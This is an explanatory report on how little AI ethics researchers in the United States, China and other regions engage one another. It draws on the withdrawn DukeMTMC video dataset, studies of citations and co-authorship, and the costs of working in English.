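# Why AI ethics researchers in different countries rarely engage each other, and what could change it

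## The communities, and a case in which they did not talk

AI ethics research is the study of what is right or harmful in building and using artificial intelligence. Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists work on it in the United States, Europe, China, Japan, India, Africa and Latin America, but they seldom cite, review or answer colleagues in other regions. They form separate research communities, whose members read, cite, review and meet one another more than they do outsiders. Explanations include language, career incentives, visas and sanctions, different research questions, and mistrust. The usual proposals for reducing the separation are joint workshops, shared norms and peer review by researchers from more than one region. The divide between the United States and China is the best documented, and the history of one video dataset illustrates it.

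### The Duke videos

In March 2014, researchers at Duke University in North Carolina set up eight cameras on campus and filmed students walking between classes. Each camera recorded about 85 minutes, and the footage came to more than two million frames showing some 2,000 people. In September 2016, with colleagues in Modena, Italy, they published it as DukeMTMC (for "multi-target, multi-camera"), a shared test for software that follows several people from one camera to the next. A derived dataset, DukeMTMC-ReID, contained the same people cropped into single images. It was used for a related task, person re-identification, in which software recognises the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras.

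Duke's institutional review board, which approves research on human subjects, had allowed the team to film only in a defined indoor space and to share the data only with researchers who requested it, according to the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle (*A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces*, 2019). The team filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible, apologised in a letter to the same newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He had put posters at every entrance to the filmed area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their images erased, and nobody wrote in. Later critics objected that the students had never consented, but Duke gave the breach of protocol as its reason for taking the site down on 25 April 2019, after press reports had prompted the board to investigate.

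By then, researchers in several countries had used the data. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace traced the papers that used it and, as The Duke Chronicle reported, verified 143 citations from China, 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included two military academies and four companies that had supplied police with facial recognition software. But more than half of the verified use was outside China. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) also lists work by Microsoft, work linked to the US Department of Homeland Security and to IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and one joint paper by University College London and China's National University of Defense Technology. The US Army had helped to pay for the original filming. In Harvey's view, Chinese companies had the same technical reasons for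 using the data as American and European ones.

*One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022), a study of citations between the two countries, brought the episode into the debate about research communities. It reports that researchers in China kept using the Duke data after its removal, and that a similar dataset, Market-1501, also stayed in active use. Market-1501 comes from six cameras in front of a supermarket at Tsinghua University in Beijing and has 32,668 images of 1,501 people. The paper adds that nobody can know whether American researchers would have persuaded the Chinese users that such data is ethically hazardous, because the Americans never discussed it with them.

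Two of the three papers that Zhao and colleagues cite as evidence of continued use date from 2017 and 2018, before the data was withdrawn, so other studies give better evidence. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2020) counted at least 135 papers that had used the data since June 2019, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), the same three Princeton researchers examined a 20% sample of the papers citing the data or its derivatives. They found 73 uses in papers from 2020 alone, which suggests roughly 365 in the full set if the sample is representative. These are worldwide totals, so they don't show how much of the later use was Chinese. Some of the papers passed peer review at leading international conferences.

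Researchers have continued to use the Duke datasets. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) notes that the datasets' proposers abandoned them over privacy, then reports results on them. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) still names DukeMTMC and Market-1501 as the two most widely used datasets in the work it covers. By contrast, *Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID* (2022) leaves the Duke data out, and *TransMatcher* (2021) includes one comparison on it, with a footnote discouraging further use.

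Part of the explanation is that the withdrawal was poorly publicized. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) found that the dataset's website gave no reason for the withdrawal and that its makers had not publicly told people to stop using the data. The apology had appeared in a student newspaper. A doctoral student in Hangzhou who went looking in 2020 would have found a dead link for the original videos and a working download for DukeMTMC-ReID. Luccioni and colleagues attribute the continued use to poor notice and little discussion, not malevolent intent, but they start from that assumption and did not test it.

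### What happened when reviewers objected

In 2020, reviewers for NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest machine learning conferences, put the argument to at least two groups of the Chinese users, so it is too strong to say that nobody did. The record of the two groups' papers is also a good guide to how conference review works.

Authors submit a full paper, without their names on it, by a fixed deadline. Several reviewers, all other researchers in the field, score it and write comments. The authors send back a short rebuttal, and the reviewers may then change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and rebuttal and recommends acceptance or rejection. The program chairs, who run the selection for the whole conference, make the final decision. Some conferences have added an ethics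 step. At ICCV, a computer vision conference, the *Ethics Guidelines* allow reviewers to flag a paper, and an ethics committee then advises on it.

*Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) came from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and relied heavily on the Duke data. One reviewer estimated that about 80% of the experiments used it. Another tried to download the data, failed, and told the researchers that Duke had taken it down over privacy. A third admitted in the published reviews that they hadn't known this either. The researchers still cited Duke results in their rebuttal, which annoyed one reviewer. The paper then went to the conference's ethics panel, whose members doubted that all the students had known about the filming and recommended that no accepted paper use the data. One panel member thought the researchers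 might have been unaware of the problem because other people used the data uncritically, and that such awareness "may vary geographically".

The area chair did not think it fair to reject the paper on this ground alone. The dataset had been withdrawn fairly recently, and papers at another leading conference that year had used it, so the authors needed it for comparison. The published decision was a rare conditional acceptance, which required the authors to remove every Duke result, state that the dataset should no longer be used, and reproduce their findings on other data. *The Dilemma of TriHard Loss and an Element-Weighted TriHard Loss*, by Lv, Gu and Liu at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, received the same conditions.

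Both groups complied. The Hong Kong group also posted the condition in *SpCL* (2020), its public code repository, with a notice that the Duke data "should no longer be used". Publication depended on complying, so it is hard to tell whether the argument persuaded them. Both published papers report results on Market-1501 instead, and neither conference decision mentions that dataset. Duke withdrew its data over a breach of its own protocol, which settles nothing about footage from Beijing. Zhao and colleagues, who call the two datasets similar, do not say what the people outside the supermarket had been told. Their question is therefore narrower but still open. Some Chinese users did hear the objection, but from reviewers with power over their paper, and there is no record of how they would have responded in an open discussion.

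The people who went on using the data in this case were computer vision researchers, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers was as unaware as the authors. Some of what looks like a gap between China and the United States is therefore a gap between people who build computer vision systems and people who write about their ethics, and that gap exists inside every country. Conferences have since adopted rules that narrow it. In November 2021, CVPR, another computer vision conference, added guidance on withdrawn datasets to its *Reviewer Guidelines*. *About Datasets* requires authors to justify any use of such data and bars referees from demanding comparisons on it, which removes the pressure the area chair recognised in 2020.

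### Where the work appears

Two conferences specialise in AI ethics, FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society). Both began in 2018. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) counted 535 papers at the two up to 2021 and read nearly all of them. They divide the field into three overlapping strands, which are applied Western moral philosophy, mathematical and statistical work on fairness, and the strand they favour, research on who holds power over data and algorithms and who is harmed. They say that this is AI ethics as Western societies conceive it, and that attempts to bring in non-Western thought remain marginal. American researchers are heavily represented at FAccT and Chinese researchers are few, as Zhao and colleagues note, even though China is second only to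 the United States in papers at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference where ethics is a side interest.

The programmes of FAccT and AIES do not include everyone who works on AI ethics. Much Chinese work on the ethics of technology appears in Chinese-language journals, for which the main database is CNKI, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure. Researchers in Japan and Latin America also have journals in their own languages. A scholar who searches only the English-language proceedings will find few Chinese ethicists and may wrongly conclude that there are few.

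Discipline also affects where AI ethics researchers publish. In computer science, a leading conference reviews complete papers, rejects most of them, and publishes the rest as final versions in its proceedings, all within a few months. A paper there can do more for a career than a journal article. In philosophy and law, a conference talk usually presents a draft, often chosen from an abstract, and the later article or book earns the credit. A computer scientist and a philosopher with the same argument about consent will therefore tend to send it to different places, even if they work in the same building.

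### Four levels of engagement

"Engagement" can mean anything from having heard of someone to sitting on a committee with them. It helps to separate four levels, because each leaves different evidence.

| Level | What it involves | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Being aware that another community's work exists | Few; mostly answers in surveys and interviews |
| Reading | Taking in what the work contains | Citations |
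| Answering | Responding to an argument where its authors can see the response | Published replies, critical discussion in later papers, open reviews and rebuttals |
| Deciding jointly | Settling something together, such as a paper's conclusions or a conference's rules | Co-authorship, shared membership of committees |

Citations and reviews are imperfect traces of engagement. Peng and colleagues sampled 275 papers that cited the Duke data or a derivative and found that only 114 had used it. They also warn that papers can use a dataset without citing the expected source. A citation may mean that someone studied an argument or just copied a reference. Reviews are even harder to trace because most venues keep them private, so much of the response to other researchers' work leaves no public record.

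The levels also don't have to come in order. Reviewers answered the Hong Kong group about a withdrawal that the group may not have known of. Researchers can also engage closely on one matter and not at all on another. Chinese researchers cited the Duke dataset more than anyone else, and researchers in London wrote a paper using it with Chinese military researchers. The field was well connected by citations and co-authorship, but those connections led to very little discussion of whether anybody should be using the footage. The committee that drafted a provisional code of ethics for NeurIPS had no member based in Asia.

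Review can push authors from one level to the next. The reviewers of the Hong Kong paper told its authors to explain how their method differed from momentum contrast, an existing technique for learning from unlabelled images, and the published version includes a paragraph on this. But reviewers can only ask for literature they know. If none of them reads Chinese, they won't ask that a paper on privacy address an objection in a Chinese journal.

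### When separation does harm

Much of the separation is ordinary specialisation. A lawyer in São Paulo who writes about Brazilian data protection has little need to cite work on care robots in Japan. Birhane and colleagues argue that the field needs more ethics tied to concrete uses and to the experience of the people affected. Such work will often be local. Low citation between two regions is not evidence of damage if their researchers are working on different problems.

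The lack of contact is more worrying when communities share a dataset, a conference, or the people who bear the consequences. The students in the Duke videos had good reason to care what researchers in Beijing or London did with their images, but the notice that might have reached those researchers went out through a campus newspaper. Rules also work less well when they are introduced without discussion. NeurIPS could remove the Duke results from two papers, but it had no authority over papers published elsewhere, where researchers continued to use the data.

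The American critics lost something too. If the objection to filming passers-by on a campus is sound, it presumably applies to Market-1501 as well, unless what people were told or could expect in a public place differed in some relevant way. Researchers at Tsinghua would be the obvious people to ask, and the critics could have learned from the answer whether their argument held outside Duke.

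## Measuring the separation in citations and co-authorship

The Duke videos are one case. To measure how much researchers in different countries ignore one another in general, people have mostly counted citations and joint papers. Zhao and colleagues' count at NeurIPS is the most direct one for the United States and China.

### Citations at NeurIPS

Zhao and colleagues started with the 9,460 papers that NeurIPS published from 2012 to 2021. They took the reference lists from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, and looked up the authors' employers in AMiner, a database run by a Chinese company. They dropped 4,038 papers for which AMiner listed no author, which left 5,422. They then assigned institutions to countries, partly by place names and partly by hand. They excluded the laboratories of multinationals such as Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Huawei, whose authors usually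 don't state which office they work in. They also removed papers from outside China, the United States and Europe, and papers with authors in more than one of these regions. That left 1,792 papers, or 19% of the original number.

American papers are 60% of this final set and Chinese papers 34%. Their citations went as follows:

| Citing papers | Citations to American papers | Citations to Chinese papers |
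|---|---|---|
| American | 41% | 9% |
| Chinese | 34% | 21% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because authors also cite work from Europe and elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each country under-cites the other, and that the effect is stronger on the American side. They also find that American authors cite European papers more often than Chinese ones, even though the set contains about six times as many Chinese papers.

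The set is not a fair sample of the conference. Chinese institutions produced 13.6% of NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021, according to the study, but 34% of the papers that survived the filters. Zhao and colleagues suspect that AMiner covers Chinese researchers better than others. Removing the multinationals probably also excluded more American papers than Chinese ones. The filters excluded every paper written jointly across the regions too, and so some of the researchers with the closest foreign contacts. On the other hand, the study counts a laboratory in the United States as American even if nearly everyone in it is a student from China, which Zhao and colleagues think could hide part of the division.

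### Which side prefers its own work more

Whether 9% is low depends on how many Chinese papers there were to cite. Dividing the ratio of home to foreign citations by the ratio of home to foreign papers available can account for this. A result of 1 means no preference for home papers, and a result of 2 means authors are twice as likely to cite a given home paper as a given foreign one.

If the 1,792 papers are the baseline, American authors strongly favour American over Chinese work, by a factor of (41/9) ÷ (60/34), or about 2.6. On the same baseline, Chinese authors hardly favour Chinese over American work, with a factor of (21/34) ÷ (34/60), or about 1.1.

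But authors choose their references from earlier literature, not from the set of citing papers. A paper from 2018 cites work from 2012 or 1998, when, as Zhao and colleagues note, China published much less. If that earlier literature held four American papers for every Chinese one, the American factor would fall to about 1.1 and the Chinese factor would rise to about 2.5, reversing the conclusion.

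Nobody seems to have measured the right ratio, but two counts made for other purposes give a rough idea of the range. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) lists 1,066 highly cited journal articles from the United States and 376 from China, or 2.8 to 1. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) covers 143 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that used crowdsourced workers. Of these, 86 had a first author in the United States and 17 had one in China, or about 5 to 1. Neither count is a good stand-in, because the first includes only highly cited articles, so any neglect of Chinese work has already affected it, and the second covers only one kind of paper.

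| Baseline | American papers per Chinese paper | American preference for home work | Chinese preference for home work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NeurIPS set itself | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Highly cited journal articles | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Assumed ratio | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| NeurIPS papers using crowdsourcing | 5.1 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

If there are about 2.7 American papers for every Chinese one, American and Chinese authors favour their own country's papers equally. If there are more than 4.6, American authors would appear to favour Chinese papers over American ones. The published percentages therefore can't show which country's authors neglect the other's work more.

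They do support a weaker claim. Among citations to the two countries, the odds that an American author picks an American paper are 41 to 9, while the odds that a Chinese author picks one are 34 to 21. The first odds are about 2.8 times the second ((41 × 21) ÷ (9 × 34)). This ratio doesn't depend on the baseline, so the two preferences in every row of the table multiply to the same figure. It would be 1 if authors in both countries chose from the same literature without regard to origin.

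The two groups may not have had the same literature to cite. China's share of NeurIPS grew quickly, so the Chinese papers in the set are probably newer on average, and their authors had more recent Chinese work to cite. If the ratio of American to Chinese work available was 4 to 1 for the American authors but 3 to 1 for the Chinese ones, the figure of 2.8 falls to 2.1. Zhao and colleagues don't mention matching papers by year. The separation would probably remain after such a correction, but its size is uncertain.

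The baseline has also changed considerably since 2021. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis by the tracking service AI World, reported by The Wire China. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a study that traced the careers of more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors and found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. No one appears to have repeated the NeurIPS citation count on papers this recent. If American authors still gave 41% of their citations to American papers and 9% to Chinese ones, in a literature with equal numbers of each, their home preference would be about 4.6.

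### Three explanations for the same numbers

Authors who are indifferent to nationality can still rarely cite papers from another country if researchers there work on different subjects, though people often read low citation as neglect. Suppose a literature contains 350 American papers, 280 on algorithmic fairness and 70 on tracking pedestrians, and 100 Chinese papers, 30 on fairness and 70 on tracking. Everyone cites at random within their own subject.

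American papers then make up 90% of the fairness literature and half of the tracking literature. American authors, who mostly write about fairness, give 82% of their citations to American papers and 18% to Chinese ones. Chinese authors give 62% to American papers and 38% to Chinese ones. These are the same proportions as at NeurIPS (41 to 9 and 34 to 21), although no one in the example has neglected anyone else's work.

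Some evidence suggests that subjects do differ in this way. Zhao and colleagues give the example of multi-object tracking, an active area in China that some North American researchers avoid because of criticism over the misuse of biometric data. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reported that a 2026 index of AI research found that work in mainland China concentrates most heavily on popular topics, while American work covers a wider range. That finding is hard to interpret, because popular topics are by definition ones that many people work on, so Americans ought to find a good deal of Chinese work relevant to them.

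Zhao and colleagues also give two examples that are harder to explain by topic, because both are general techniques with no obvious link to local concerns. PCANet, a method for classifying images from a laboratory in Singapore, had 1,200 citations, largely from Chinese or other East Asian institutions. Deep Forests, an alternative to neural networks from Nanjing University, had more than 600, mostly from Chinese institutions. But these are two hand-picked cases, and the researchers do not report how American techniques of similar standing spread.

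A difference in quality could explain why Americans give Chinese papers only 9% of their citations, but not why Chinese authors give them 21%. If Chinese papers were weaker on average and everyone could tell, both groups would cite fewer of them, by the same proportion. Quality could produce the gap only if strong papers tended to cite strong papers and routine papers routine ones, and if the strong and routine citing papers also divided by nationality. The arithmetic of the example would then be the same, with "strong" and "routine" in place of fairness and tracking. This seems less likely than a split by subject, because all the citing papers had passed review at the same conference.

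Neglect means that authors pass over foreign papers that are as relevant and as good as the home papers they cite. With the same 350 and 100 papers all on a single subject, the NeurIPS proportions would appear if American authors were 1.3 times as likely to cite a home paper as an equally suitable Chinese one, and Chinese authors were 2.2 times as likely to cite a home paper as an equally suitable American one. Some of these authors might never have heard of the foreign work, and others might have dismissed it unread. Zhao and colleagues have only anecdotes about this. They report that Chinese researchers at conferences often talk and eat in separate groups, and that a prominent professor from outside China once advised students on Twitter to skip talks by Chinese authors, saying they would be hard to follow or poor.

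Distinguishing between the three explanations requires comparing papers that match in subject and quality. Two studies in other fields have made part or most of this comparison.

### Language processing: same venue, same topic

In *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022) built a citation network from about 70,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language). Authors in each of the ten countries with the most papers cited work from their own country most, and also cited American, British, German and Canadian work heavily.

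The team then compared papers within the same venue. In all 13 venues they examined, the median American paper had more citations than the venue's median, while the median Chinese and Indian papers had fewer. The median Japanese paper had fewer in 12. The gap narrowed only a little when the team compared papers on the same topic, which they identified from pairs of words in the titles. In relation extraction (finding how people or things in a text are connected), 100 American papers had a median of 10 citations and 81 Chinese papers had a median of 6. In sentiment analysis, the medians were 7 and 4.

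So topic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least at this level of detail. But the comparison counts citations from all countries, including the authors' own, which gives American authors the advantage of a large home readership. It also pools papers from different years, so newer Chinese papers have had less time to collect citations. And papers at the same venue can vary a lot in quality. Rungta and colleagues say they did not study causes.

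They found that authors in the ten countries have spread their references more evenly across countries. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 when citations go equally to all countries and close to 1 when they go to very few, fell from 0.60 in 2000 to 0.39 in 2021. But over the same period, the gap in average citations per paper between the most and least cited of the ten countries more than doubled, from about 6 to 15.

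The separation is much greater for countries outside the ten. Authors in Africa, South America and South-East Asia together wrote 3.7% of the papers, compared with 65% for North America and Western Europe. Researchers in Africa and South America had few foreign co-authors, and more of those were in Asia and Europe than in North America. Since 2000, their collaborations have become more concentrated on a few regions.

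### Chemistry: same quality as well

The best test of whether scientists neglect Chinese work comes from chemistry. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, chose that field because Chinese chemists are among the world's best, so poor research could not easily explain a lack of citations. In the raw data, American authors cited Chinese articles 48% less often than articles from other foreign countries. The gap was 34% among articles published in the same year and 24% among articles published in the same journal and year.

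They then made a much closer comparison in three steps. First, they matched articles by leading chemists in China with articles by leading chemists in countries other than China and the United States. Matched articles appeared in the same journal and year, had similar numbers of authors, and had lead scientists who finished their doctorates at about the same time. They also had similar numbers of citations from outside the United States, which served as the measure of quality. Citations from China counted for less in this measure because Chinese authors cite one another so much. The matching produced a sample of 6,905 Chinese articles and 9,287 others.

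In the second step they listed the American articles that could reasonably have cited each one, using software that finds related articles in PubMed, a medical and scientific database, from titles, abstracts and keywords. This gave 188,753 pairs, each made up of an article and an American article that might cite it. Finally, they estimated how the chance of a citation changed if the lead scientist worked in China. The average chance was 3.2%, and for a Chinese article it was 0.9 percentage points, or 28%, lower.

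The difference stayed about the same after adjustment for the mix of countries active in each subfield, geographical distance, and whether English was an official language where the scientist worked. Retractions in a subfield had no significant effect on it. No other leading country had a similar shortfall in American citations, and Swiss and German work received somewhat more than expected.

Hostility to Chinese people is also an unlikely cause, because scientists with Chinese names who worked outside China did not face the discount. Personal connections seem to matter more. Having trained in the United States roughly halved the discount for scientists in China, and American authors with Chinese names cited Chinese articles about as readily as other foreign ones. An article was 5 percentage points more likely to be cited when a past collaborator was among the citing authors, an increase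 larger than the average chance of a citation. This pattern is more consistent with researchers not knowing about the work than with their having read and rejected it, but the data cannot show what anyone had read.

In an earlier working paper version of the study, under the same title, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) also briefly checked citations in the opposite direction. Chinese chemists cited American work at least as much as other foreign work, and possibly slightly more. In chemistry, then, the neglect appears to be mainly of Chinese work by American researchers. The same may not be true in AI, because the study covers elite scientists who publish in English-language journals, while AI researchers rely on conferences and circulate much of their work online before review.

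The same three economists also published results that seem to place the problem on the Chinese side. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) examined 202 million citations to articles in 461 leading journals across 20 fields. Of the citations to Chinese articles, 57.2% came from authors in China. To allow for China's size, they subtracted its share of the world's publications and called the remaining 42.3 percentage points "home bias". The American figure was 15.9 percentage points. China had the largest home bias of any country in 18 of the 20 fields.

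This measure starts from the citations a country receives, whereas the NeurIPS figures start from the citations its authors give, so the two are not directly comparable. The home share can also rise either because Chinese authors cite one another too much or because foreigners cite them too little. *Paper tiger?* emphasises the first explanation and suggests that Chinese scientists may cite colleagues who could influence their grants and promotions. In support, it reports that home citations in the most home-biased countries are less often on the same topic as the article they cite. But in the working paper on chemistry, Qiu and colleagues attributed part of China's home bias to missing foreign citations. Both probably contribute, but no one has measured them separately in AI research.

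### Joint papers

Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). But the two countries also publish the most, so many joint papers are to be expected.

The trend depends on how one adjusts for that growth. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in Web of Science, a database of journals and proceedings. She told The Wire China that the share of papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers has fallen in recent years, and that their collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. Scientists interviewed for the same article blamed visa limits and fear of investigation, among other things.

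*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) dates the separation much earlier. It uses almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, and later papers citing them, to build a network of joint papers and another of citations for each year. For each year it also generates 500 random networks in which every country keeps, on average, its actual number of partner countries and its actual total of joint papers or citations. Comparing the real and random networks shows whether two countries are more closely linked than their size alone would predict.

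The United States and China have had the most joint papers and mutual citations of any pair since 2008, and both numbers kept rising to the end of the data. But the numbers in the random networks rose faster, so the two countries moved apart from 2000 onwards in both co-authorship and citation, relative to what their size would predict. This is compatible with Zhang's peak in 2019, since the number of joint papers can grow while their share of a larger total falls. The trend since 2000 suggests that the disputes of the past few years worsened a separation already under way.

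WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* reports that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, or about 3%, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. WIRED took this as a sign of surprisingly close contact, but without the same count for earlier years, it is hard to say whether 3% is high or low.

Gallo and colleagues also found that, relative to the random networks, Britain and Germany drew closer to the United States and further from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel drew closer to both. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States, although Indian and American researchers still collaborate more than chance would predict. Researchers in South America, the Arab countries and the former Soviet republics formed clusters of their own.

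The countries that publish the most have mostly been moving apart from one another, including within Europe. Researchers in Britain, Germany, France and Italy work with smaller neighbours more than would be expected by chance, but not with each other. Political rivalry can hardly explain that. Large research communities may simply find most of the partners they need at home or in smaller countries nearby, which could also explain some of the distance between the United States and China. Comparing co-authorship with a random network also doesn't account for subject, so the three explanations for low citation apply here too.

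### Papers on AI ethics

All of these studies concern AI in general, one branch of it, or other sciences. No study appears to have counted how often AI ethics papers from one country cite those from another. The closest is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which maps co-authorship among papers on AI ethics and AI safety. It groups authors by field, so it can't show whether ethicists in different countries work together. Other studies have counted papers by country, which measures output but not who reads it. *Towards a Privacy and Security-Aware Framework for Ethical AI* (2024) reviewed work from 2020 to 2023 in the Scopus database and found that Asian countries including China, India, Japan and South Korea contributed 19.81% of the studies, and Australia and Germany 10.38% each.

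The figures for machine learning may be a poor guide to ethics, and could be either too high or too low. Since much ethical work is local for good reason, a simple count would probably exaggerate neglect among ethicists. But the databases behind most of these studies leave out much of what Chinese ethicists write. Even in chemistry, Qiu and colleagues had to exclude journals published in China, which almost only Chinese researchers cite, and they warn that this may make their 28% too low. The omission could matter much more in AI ethics, where far more of the work appears in Chinese-language journals.

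## Language: who can read whom, and what translation fixes

Language can keep research from reaching foreign readers in several ways. Writing it in English may take the author too much time or money. If it appears in another language, the databases that foreigners search may not include it. People who could have it translated may not know it exists, and any translation may change its meaning. Cheap machine translation helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

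### The cost of working in English

The most detailed figures come from environmental science. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 survey of 908 researchers of eight nationalities. It groups their countries into those with low average English proficiency (Bangladesh, Nepal and Japan), those with moderate proficiency (Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine) and those where English is an official language (Britain and Nigeria). All the respondents had published at least one English-language paper as first author. They reported how long they had spent on the last English paper they read, the last one they wrote and the last talk they prepared.

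| Cost | Moderate proficiency | Low proficiency | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | 47% | 91% | – |
| Extra time to write a paper | 51% | 30% | – |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | 94% | 38% | – |
| Have had a paper rejected over its English | 38% | 36% | 14% |
| Often or always told to improve the English in revision | 43% | 43% | 3% |

The figures for reading, writing and rejection compare researchers who had published only one paper in English. At that stage, the extra reading time could add up to 19 working days a year. The gap in writing time disappeared among more experienced researchers, perhaps because many who struggled had left research. About 30% of the early-career Japanese and Spanish respondents often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks.

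All of this rests on the respondents' own estimates, and authors can't always tell why a journal turned them down. A reviewer who finds an argument muddled may complain about the English. Conversely, *Science over language* cites evidence that reviewers often rate the science itself lower when the English falls short of native fluency. Oddly, researchers from low-proficiency countries needed less extra time for writing and talks than those from moderate-proficiency countries. To explain the result for talks, Amano and colleagues suggest that in poorer countries only people who could afford an education in English become researchers.

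The respondents worked in fields such as ecology and conservation biology, not AI ethics, and none were Chinese nationals. The language burden could be lighter for a computer scientist whose paper is mostly equations and tables, and heavier for a philosopher whose argument depends on exact wording. Nobody seems to have measured it for either group.

Researchers may prefer to work in English even when it takes them much longer. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* reports that Colombian biologists estimated they spent an average of 97 extra hours, or nearly two and a half working weeks, writing a paper in English. Even so, they appeared to prefer reading and writing articles in English. For many researchers in Latin America, then, English may make it much harder to take part in international research without being a reason to stay out of it.

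The difficulty of working in English also doesn't explain every case of neglect. Nigerian and Indian scholars commonly work in English already. Amano and colleagues point out that few languages outside the richer countries have an up-to-date scientific vocabulary, so their speakers often have to study science in English. Yet Rungta and colleagues found that in language processing, the median Indian paper had fewer citations than the median paper at the same venue, and translation would not help those papers.

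### Literature outside the usual databases

An author who publishes in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish avoids these difficulties but may not appear in foreign searches. Researchers abroad could miss a considerable amount of Chinese work this way. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) reports that a CNKI search for the Chinese phrase for "AI ethics" found 151 articles from the first half of 2025 alone. By comparison, FAccT (2026) accepted 325 papers for its annual conference. The two numbers aren't equivalent, since a search result can be a slight piece and FAccT rejects two thirds of its submissions. But they suggest that one Chinese search phrase turns up about as many articles in a year as the best-known specialist conference publishes.

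China also has its own citation index for the social sciences, the CSSCI, which Nanjing University created in 1998. It covers more than 600 journals, chosen from over 2,700. By 2018, only 454 of the papers in it were in a language other than Chinese, and fewer than 2% had an author from another country. A Chinese legal scholar can therefore build a reputation and a citation record in an index that most foreign colleagues never use.

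### One-way reading

Chinese social scientists do read foreign work. *The citation advantage of foreign language references for Chinese social science papers* (Gong, Xie and colleagues, 2019) examined 950,302 Chinese-language papers from the CSSCI. The share that cited at least one foreign-language work rose from 11.7% in 1998 to 54.4% in 2013. English accounted for 96.4% of the foreign references over that period, so these papers rarely cited Japanese or Korean work in the original.

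The share of papers citing at least one foreign-language work was 82% in psychology, 29% in political science and 11% in journalism and communication. Philosophy was not among the 13 disciplines. A single foreign reference is weak evidence of engagement, but the count also misses some foreign reading because the index classes books translated into Chinese separately, so citing Kant in translation doesn't count.

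Reading English also seems to help Chinese researchers get cited at home. Papers with foreign references received about three times as many citations from Chinese colleagues within five years as papers without any, and an advantage remained after Gong and colleagues adjusted for discipline, journal, institution and co-authorship. Part of the remaining gap may exist because stronger researchers read more widely. There is no sign that American ethicists benefit comparably from citing Chinese articles.

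The public debate on AI ethics in China shows the same pattern. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) analysed 395 articles on WeChat, a messaging and publishing app, and 372 posts on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Researchers in AI ethics and governance wrote almost half of the articles. About two thirds of the articles cited sources from the United States, Europe or both, and some discussed at length how the European Union's ethics guidelines might apply to Chinese schools and hospitals. Zhihu users, mostly members of the general public, seldom cited foreign sources, though they often mentioned American science fiction.

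Reading a lot of foreign work can also crowd out local evidence. Most of the WeChat examples of harmful bias came from abroad, such as Amazon's recruiting software, which favoured men. The main Chinese example was discriminatory pricing by commercial platforms. Reading foreign work has not led to much further contact, either. Mao (2022) later summarised the study in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* and noted that Chinese participants knew the foreign literature and policies well but rarely called for international collaboration.

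In the other direction, the evidence is mostly testimony. Mao and Shi-Kupfer write that the Chinese discussions had "gone unnoticed" until then. Di Toro finds frequent references to Western philosophy in Chinese essays on AI ethics, but very little interest in Confucianism or Buddhism among European and North American authors. She gives no counts for either. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, who are researchers in Britain and China, observe in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that many leading Asian AI scholars are fluent in English, while far fewer Western researchers are fluent in Mandarin or Japanese. They also mention that a 2017 book on AI strategy from the Chinese company Tencent received little coverage in English, though it analyses ethics and governance in depth. The imbalance is hardly in doubt, but nobody appears to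 have counted how many Western AI ethics papers cite anything in an East Asian language.

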